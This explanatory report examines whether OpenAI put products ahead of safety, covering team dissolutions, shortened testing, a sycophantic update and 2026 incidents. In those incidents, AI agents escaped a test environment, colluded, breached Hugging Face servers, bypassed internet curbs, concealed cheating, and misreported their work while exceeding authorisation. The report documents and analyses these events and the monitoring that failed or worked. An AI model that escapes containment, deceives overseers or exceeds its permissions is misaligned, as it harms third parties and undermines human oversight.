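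### Three teams and how they ended

| Team | Task | Size | Dates | Where its people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI more capable than people | About 25 | July 2023 to May 2024 | The wider research division, or out of the company |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world could cope with AGI | Not public | Closed in October 2024 | Other teams |
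| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity | Seven | September 2024 to early 2026 | Other teams |

OpenAI planned Superalignment as a four-year programme and ended it after ten months. Two weeks after the team's leaders quit, The Information reported that OpenAI had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm so that they would not work in isolation. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Her source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and still had friends at the company. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over as head of alignment and left three months later.

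AGI Readiness produced advice and papers rather than training methods. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had spent more than six years at OpenAI, led the team as senior adviser. The public learned of its closure from Brundage's announcement that he was leaving. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever gave a reason. A company would normally replace the leader of a team whose work it considered essential, so Brundage's departure alone may not explain the closure.

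Despite its name, Mission Alignment was not an alignment research group. Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead it on 25 September 2024, the same day Mira Murati and two senior researchers said they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had since moved all seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI reportedly called this a routine reorganisation, which is believable for a team of seven. Achiam left about six months later.

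Of the three closures, Superalignment's is the strongest evidence for Leike's claim, because OpenAI went on building more capable models without the team it had set up to work out how to control them. The closure of AGI Readiness is the next strongest, because a company trying to build AGI should have someone asking whether it could handle the result. The closure of Mission Alignment is the weakest, because OpenAI probably lost little technical knowledge, though a few people no longer had the job of reminding colleagues what the company was for.

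### How many people left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Goldman reported this drop of about 47 percent as "nearly half" in her headline.

Kokotajlo was estimating from outside, since he had quit that April. But Goldman names ten people who left, including Leike, Sutskever and Schulman, which accounts for most of the 14. Kokotajlo's total of 30 is only slightly more than the size of the Superalignment team, which suggests he was counting a narrow group of people who worked on the dangers of future systems. He was not counting the staff who kept ChatGPT from producing malware or abuse, and he gave no figure for new hires. His estimate is good evidence that OpenAI lost much of its expertise on long-term risk within months, but not of how much the company was spending on safety overall.

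He said the exits were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". He suspected many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for what would follow, but said he could not speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. The spokesperson did not challenge his numbers in the statement she printed.

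Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent researchers who thought the danger from AGI was overhyped and the technology decades away. If they were right, OpenAI could safely lose staff who were preparing for AGI. But OpenAI could hardly defend the losses that way, because it was telling the world that AGI was coming and that it was the company to build it safely.

### What Brundage said about readiness

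When Brundage resigned in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Frontier labs are companies that build the most advanced models. Brundage's statement supports Leike's charge less than OpenAI's critics suppose when they quote it as confirmation.

Brundage added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He also separated it from the question of whether the company and the world were on track to be ready when the time came, which was the subject of Leike's charge. Brundage did not say that OpenAI was off track, but he did say the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

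His statement also covered every other lab, including Anthropic, where Leike was then working, so it doesn't show that OpenAI in particular put products first. The whole industry might have been unready simply because the problem was hard.

His complaint about limits on what he could publish, which he gave as one reason for leaving, is more specific to the company. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. The two men knew each other's field and may have discussed the restriction, but they described it from different jobs. The restriction matters for readiness because governments and other labs can't use unpublished OpenAI research to prepare.

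### Schulman's testimony for the company

Schulman's account of his departure is the best evidence on OpenAI's side. He announced on 5 August 2024 that he was going to Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He also wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it.

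When John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, he said OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment research. He had run the company's alignment work since May, so he knew how much support it was getting. He had less reason than earlier leavers to flatter OpenAI, because it had already told departing staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. He was also joining a rival that would have been happy to hear that OpenAI neglected alignment.

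Still, it is odd to leave a company for its competitor to concentrate on a subject the company already supports well. Schulman's wish for hands-on work explains why he gave up management but not why he left OpenAI. He may have preferred Anthropic's research or the colleagues who had already gone there. Either reason would be consistent with his statement.

Leike was also describing the months before mid-May 2024, while Schulman was describing the months after that, when he was in charge and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure to show that it cared about alignment. The company may well have treated Schulman's researchers better than it had treated Leike's. If so, both men could have been honest, and Leike's resignation would have done some good.

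In 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* attributed the departure of so many of these researchers to what Altman had described as a mismatch between his "vibes" and traditional AI safety. That may have been part of the reason, but a single explanation probably doesn't account for all the departures. Schulman cited technical work, Brundage cited freedom to publish, and Kokotajlo cited lost trust.

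### The safety committee

In late May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's thread, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on "critical safety and security decisions". The Information pointed out that Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board, sat on the committee. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own safety decisions as chief executive.

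OpenAI fixed this fairly quickly. In September Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, had joined the board a month earlier. OpenAI also said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. This was a real improvement on 2023, when the directors depended on Altman to tell them what the joint panel with Microsoft had approved.

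The original committee also included five senior employees, among them Schulman and the heads of the preparedness team and safety systems. The directors kept their authority, but by April 2025 only two of the five employees who had first advised them still held the same or similar jobs.

The committee has outlasted all three teams. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review at each stage of a model's development and says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions reach them. In any case, a committee can supply only part of what Leike asked for, because it can stop a model that isn't safe enough but can't do the years of research needed to make the next one safe.

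### The alignment work that remains

In April 2026, after the New Yorker's article on Altman revived the story of the superalignment team, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" replied that the company still had an alignment team. In the post, which thezvi quotes, roon called the team "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at OpenAI. Roon, who was on the team, added that "specific teams dissolving usually has more to do with people than functions".

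If this is accurate, it is the strongest evidence against Leike's forecast. A programme of the 16 people Kokotajlo counted would not have been among the largest at OpenAI in 2026, so either the company had since hired many more alignment researchers or roon was counting people Kokotajlo would have left out. The compute roon described would also be a big change from the 1 to 2 percent that former staff reported for the superalignment team.

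But roon gave no numbers. A programme can have a lot of compute compared with other research groups and still have little compared with what goes to training new models or running ChatGPT. Roon wrote under a pseudonym and had a stake in the company's reputation, but hundreds of colleagues could see the post and would have known if it was badly wrong.

Somebody then asked roon whether anyone on the team was assigned to work on existential safety, which means preventing disasters that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. "No more or less than the original superalignment team", roon answered, and gave three examples. Researchers look for signs that models are deceiving people. They work on "confessions", in which a model learns to report honestly when it has broken its instructions. They also supervise a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers,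 to catch bad intentions early.

All three are recognisably the superalignment team's subject. Thezvi nonetheless calls most of this "mundane alignment", meaning improving present and near-future models in the hope that the methods will still work on much more capable ones. He doubts that this will be enough for superintelligence, but he had the same doubt about Superalignment, so his criticism is of the technical approach and is little evidence that OpenAI abandoned an earlier one. He also thinks OpenAI spends less on alignment than would make sense even commercially, though he has no figures for this either.

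When the New Yorker's reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." Thezvi has some sympathy, because "existential safety" isn't a standard term. The remark is better evidence that the press office was poorly briefed than that OpenAI had no one doing this research. Altman gave the reporters a vaguer answer than roon's, saying OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

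By September 2026 OpenAI was warning that the industry had yet to solve key alignment challenges, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). It gave the warning while publishing six reports on its own models, including one that had tried during training to pass on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. The deadline OpenAI set in 2023 for solving the core technical problems was then ten months away. Missing it would not prove neglect, since the Superalignment team might have missed it even with all the chips it wanted. But the gap between what the models could do and what anyone could guarantee about them is close to what Leike had feared.

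### The merger of July 2026

OpenAI reorganized its safety teams again in the summer of 2026. Wired reported on 10 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities as part of his work. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under the old structure, became interim head of safety systems.

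Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo from Wired. Chen wrote that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement he said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

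Chen's memo is unusually useful because he wrote it for colleagues, not the public. He took the faster releases as given and reorganised safety work around them. Someone who shared Leike's priorities would have first asked whether the releases should slow down. But if releases were going to come faster anyway, bringing safety staff in earlier was a sensible response.

Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. But Glaese had been running alignment, so OpenAI did not hand safety to somebody whose only job was to make models more capable.

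Heidecke's reasons for leaving are unknown. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed in August. They were part of a wider round of senior departures before OpenAI's IPO. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same few weeks, so not every exit from a safety job that summer was a protest about safety. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" just as those models were escaping their test environments.

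### The preparedness team

OpenAI treated its preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, similarly. Aleksander Madry led the team from 2023 until the company moved him to research on reasoning in mid-2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in early 2025, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work. In early 2026 OpenAI filled the post again by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the job still existed at the time of the July merger.

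The Preparedness team may have ended within weeks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and assigned biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects to senior people in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this and included OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for each type of risk, all reporting to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety.

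Both accounts have separate leaders for separate risks, and Scandinaro had moved to the narrower subject of AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts differ partly because OpenAI regards several leaders with the same boss as a team, while the Financial Times evidently didn't. In practice, it matters more whether Jain has the time and authority to put their findings together, which she might. After two years at a competitor, Leike had not changed his mind, and he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products.

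OpenAI then brought Madry back. He had left in May 2026, and Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported in October that he would work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki said he had asked Madry to help with questions about the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy. AGI Readiness once had a very similar brief, but this time the person responsible works directly with the chief scientist. Madry wrote that AI had entered a new phase in which its safety problems had to become a central priority. The appointment is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took readiness more seriously by the autumn of 2026 than they had in the previous two years.

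### Should safety researchers have their own team?

OpenAI defends nearly all these changes by arguing that safety people are more useful when they work alongside everyone else. This is a reasonable argument, and people outside the company make it too. Several safety experts told The Information in May 2024 that separating Superalignment from other teams might have been a mistake from the start, because it could create an "us-versus-them" divide between researchers. The people who train a model also know things about it that a separate team will learn late or never. And a separate safety team can become a place where, as The Next Web puts it, warnings go "to be filed rather than acted on".

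Leike's work on human feedback supports the case, since it changed how real models behaved once OpenAI built it into ChatGPT. Goldman makes the broader point that some of the best ways to control today's models came from researchers who were mainly worried about AGI.

The argument for a separate team is that research on controlling superintelligence has no launch date, so a shared team tends to put it off to work on the next launch. A researcher who spends three weeks fixing a problem in the next ChatGPT model has done useful safety work, but has spent those weeks away from research on superintelligence. With the release cycles Chen described, a launch is nearly always coming. The manager of a separate team can refuse to lend people out. Regulators and staff can also hold a named team responsible, which is harder when the decision lies with several senior people inside the groups that build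 the product.

Superalignment is a poor test of this argument, though both sides cite it. It had its own name, leaders and staff, but other executives controlled the quarterly budgets that supplied its chips. It was therefore isolated as a separate team but had little of the protection that separation can bring. Its failure shows that a separate team needs a budget other managers can't take from, but doesn't show how a team with that kind of budget would have done.

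The argument also depends on the kind of work. Alignment research probably benefits from being close to the models, because its methods protect people only if they are used. Risk assessment is more like auditing, in that its value depends on the assessor being willing to give an unwelcome answer just before a launch. That is harder if the assessor's boss is also responsible for the launch. OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 put both kinds of work under Glaese. There is a decent case for this arrangement for the research, but a much weaker one for the assessments, unless the board's committee hears from the assessors directly.

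David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 suggests that structure may not be the main problem. He had helped write the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he worked about as closely on products as safety staff can. He wrote in the Atlantic that OpenAI was not being careful enough "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. If Robinson is right, putting safety staff close to launches did not give them enough power over the timetable.

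### The evidence that would decide it

OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing a few internal records, most usefully how many people worked on controlling future systems in each quarter since 2023 and what share of research compute they had. If both numbers rose after May 2024, OpenAI kept doing this work and only reorganised who did it, as roon said. If they fell and recovered only after the incidents of July 2026, Leike's forecast was right for two years.

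Staff time sheets or project plans would test the worry about deadlines. If integrated researchers regularly drop long-term projects in the weeks before a launch and don't return to them, a separate team is worth its drawbacks. To test influence, one could compare what happened when safety staff objected to a training run or a launch before and after they joined the research division. If Chen's promise of an earlier role holds, they should raise objections sooner and have them accepted more often. A higher number of objections alone could equally mean that the models had become more dangerous.

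On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent groups that will examine its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

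Apollo's terms are better than OpenAI would need to offer for publicity alone. Apollo's six people will have four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

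The bigger limit on testing Leike's charge is that the assessors will be studying models and safeguards. They may find out whether OpenAI's alignment methods work, but they are less likely to find out whether a manager overruled a researcher or took away her chips. Staff could tell them, but Apollo may publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

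California may get further with the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November, which alleges that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation has not been proven, but a court can order a company to hand over its staffing plans, compute budgets and internal objections, and OpenAI would not get to choose which of them the state's lawyers read.

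## OpenAI's release decisions in 2025 and 2026

Leike doubted OpenAI's trajectory, so the company's later decisions matter, especially those it made when someone had doubts about a model it planned to launch. In 2025 OpenAI mostly launched anyway. It became much more willing to stop in the summer of 2026, but only after its own models had broken into another company's servers.

### From months of testing to days

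On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, and that the tests had become less thorough. The newspaper had eight sources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who used the word "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions campaigners' fears about bioweapons and a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race.

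City AM compares the new schedule with the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4, which makes the change look more recent than it was. OpenAI had already run GPT-4o's final tests in about a week in May 2024. The steepest cut therefore came before Leike's thread, and the Financial Times apparently found that the short schedule had since become normal.

It was reasonable to shorten testing somewhat, because automated tests are quick and a modest update needs less checking than a new model. These reasons would not explain why the testing had also become less thorough.

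When Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's revised Preparedness Framework, dated four days after the Financial Times report. The framework covers what to test, so it doesn't answer the complaint about how long testers had. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If staff didn't know what OpenAI had promised, it would have been hard for them to object when the company fell short.

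Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* linked the report to Leike's thread, but listed AGI among the shiny products. This reverses his position, since he wanted OpenAI to take AGI more seriously.

### The revised Preparedness Framework

Under its updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Goldman and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Persuasion had been GPT-4o's highest-rated risk category. A future model could now be far more persuasive than GPT-4o without breaching any of the framework's limits.

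OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

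A sensible argument for this clause is that OpenAI protects nobody by refusing dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model, and loses customers to the less careful company. The argument depends on OpenAI's model adding little danger, which may not be true if it is more capable or reaches more people. Rivals could also copy the clause. Each company could then lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, leaving them all with weaker protection than they had chosen for themselves.

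Leike had complained that products were displacing safety, and in this clause OpenAI set out a condition under which it could lower its safety requirements because of competition. But it also promised to admit doing so publicly, which is better than lowering them quietly. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra, the most dangerous model it had built, and claimed instead to have met its own standard.

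### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, ten days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update three days later and explained itself in a 2 May post quoted by FXStreet (2025). Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because users who tried the model had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

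OpenAI had measured users' approval partly through A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares their reactions. Such tests are bad at catching flattery, since people tend to enjoy it. OpenAI admitted that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

FXStreet reported that OpenAI admitted it had "ignored" its testers, which is stronger than anything in the quoted post. The testers gave only a vague warning. They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the same admissions as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early, which is fair, mainly because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

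The episode supports Leike's claim more directly than the Financial Times report does, because the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account rather than anonymous sources. The company does not appear to have been rushing to meet a deadline, but its managers trusted a favourable product test over professional doubts. However, OpenAI reversed the decision within days and published its reasons, which it had not done over GPT-4o's disputed persuasion results.

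### The breach of Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools on their own) began escaping from an isolated test environment at OpenAI onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. OpenAI's own customers did not lose anything in the incident.

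The agents were supposed to solve hacking problems so that OpenAI could measure how dangerous its models were. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were also supposed to work separately, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused.

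Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments and did not act on them. The dates in OpenAI's report support this.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
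| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were exchanging messages and misusing the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
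| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

The advice of 27 June is the hardest to defend. Responders already knew that the agents were communicating and misusing the network, but the test continued, and eight days later the leaders dealing with the outage didn't understand what those responders had found. OpenAI has not explained why on-call staff thought the test could go on. It published two accounts on 26 August. The shorter one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have".

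Leike had said that OpenAI needed to spend more effort on monitoring and security, among other things. By July 2026 the company was monitoring its models' chain of thought on many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Its researchers had improved that system with hindsight, so the claim doesn't establish that July's version would have done as well.

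OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The computing power that monitoring requires may also have influenced this choice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Leike's team had wanted compute for research rather than for monitoring live systems, but monitoring on that scale also has to compete for chips.

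The breach was also a failure of alignment. OpenAI's later reviews showed that the model mainly responsible had cheated and probed computer systems more as its training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. The reviews used records of the training runs, so at least some of the evidence existed before the breach.

The breach is weaker evidence that OpenAI put products first. An internal prototype that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, played a smaller part. The tests were safety work, because OpenAI needed to know what its models could do before choosing safeguards for them. Nothing in its reports suggests that OpenAI kept the tests running to meet a launch date.

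METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, could not settle that question. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything its team read dated from 7 July or later. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Those conclusions cover what the agents did, so the public still has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue.

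### The August pause and the limits on Astra

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the research tasks in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet, then restored them one at a time under new controls. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the newest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold for another ten days.

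These were products in development, so safety did take priority over them for a while. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Two weeks is a short interruption in a model's development, but the delay to the largest run probably cost more.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level for cyber ability, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading lab to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily shared its plans with the administration.

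On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same post, the company judged its safeguards good enough for release. Ordinary users would get a model that refused advanced hacking work. A small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

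OpenAI supported the decision with results from its own tests. In one, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, modelled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

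The UK government's AI Security Institute, however, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be true because the researchers tested the model in different situations. But OpenAI had designed its test around a failure it had just had and had been training the model to avoid, so a good score is limited evidence about other kinds of failure.

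The 2023 framework would have required Astra to have a rating of medium or lower after safeguards. OpenAI instead judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A model could pass both tests, and OpenAI may have thought Astra would, but readers can no longer compare a published rating after safeguards with a fixed limit.

Astra's release counts against Leike's forecast, since OpenAI slowed down and limited the most dangerous features before making the model public. OpenAI was less cautious during development. It required monitoring of all Astra's work with tools only from 7 August, when it realised how capable the model might be. By then Astra had been working inside the company for some time, so the risk was not limited to customers.

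### A second pause

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report, in which the company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

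The monitoring worked much better than in July. An alert came after 15 minutes, according to Mint, whereas OpenAI had taken until 19 July to notice an intrusion that began on 11 July. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it. Somebody did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of an alert of the highest severity unless they could show the alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert was in that category, but the new rules were meant to prevent this sort of confusion.

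After an agent consulted a chatbot, OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. This response was much more cautious than the one in early July, when agents had taken administrator control of an internal service and OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding out.

The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the September pause came on a Friday, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The agents found keys used to access government data at the Education Department, and they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose non-public information.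 Transluce also described a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the chatbot incident, while the newspaper places it amid reports of agents going rogue and demands that AI companies slow down. Both explanations could be true. But the chatbot incident happened five days before the announcement, so the embarrassing news from Washington may have affected how far the pause went or when OpenAI made it public.

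### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

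According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. Customers would have noticed the improvement, since an agent that keeps trying gets more work done, but persistence had also helped to cause the July breach. OpenAI held the model back in September 2026 because of test results, whereas in April 2025 it had overridden its testers' doubts and released an update that users liked.

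OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is the clearest case since Leike resigned of the company putting safety before a product. It had a planned release month, a finished candidate and its annual developer conference the next day, and it cancelled the launch before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* cites the Journal's view that big developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

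But the decision was easier than it sounds. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it was giving up an improvement rather than its flagship. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and many business customers would refuse to use it. A harder test would be a model that customers badly want but that mainly endangers other people. The Journal did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

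### Pressure from outside, and the distance from May 2024

By the time OpenAI made its 2026 decisions, ignoring safety had become risky for the company. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. By August, lawmakers were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI also had legal duties that did not exist when Leike left, and it had written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

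OpenAI also faced pressure to keep going. President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and competitors were still releasing models. OpenAI therefore chose to slow down when it could probably have found political cover for carrying on. It may have done so out of conviction, or only to protect itself after a public scandal while legislators were watching, and the public record looks the same either way. More pauses after the scandal has faded, over problems unknown outside the company, would be better evidence of a changed culture.

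OpenAI's competitors had similar problems, which makes it harder to blame the incidents on OpenAI's priorities in particular. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped their test environments or faked results. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic, where Leike now works, weakened its written commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's ability to control it. OpenAI may still have been unready, but this evidence suggests that a lab could be unready because the whole industry was moving too fast, even if its leaders cared about safety more than most.

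These events came more than two years after Leike's thread. In May 2024 OpenAI's models could not have done what its agents did in July 2026, and Mira Murati, who had refused the extra time for GPT-4o, had left long before the later events. The gaps in monitoring could have come from neglect that Leike saw or from decisions others made after he left. The pauses are not evidence that OpenAI was cautious earlier, because a company can learn from a disaster. If OpenAI improved partly because people like Leike complained in public, its better record in 2026 would even count in his favour.

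Besides describing OpenAI's past, Leike made a forecast about how ready the company would be when more powerful models arrived. They did arrive, and in July 2026 OpenAI's monitoring and security were not ready for a model it had already built. That outcome matches what he feared, but it doesn't prove he was right to expect it in May 2024, when OpenAI still had two years to change course.
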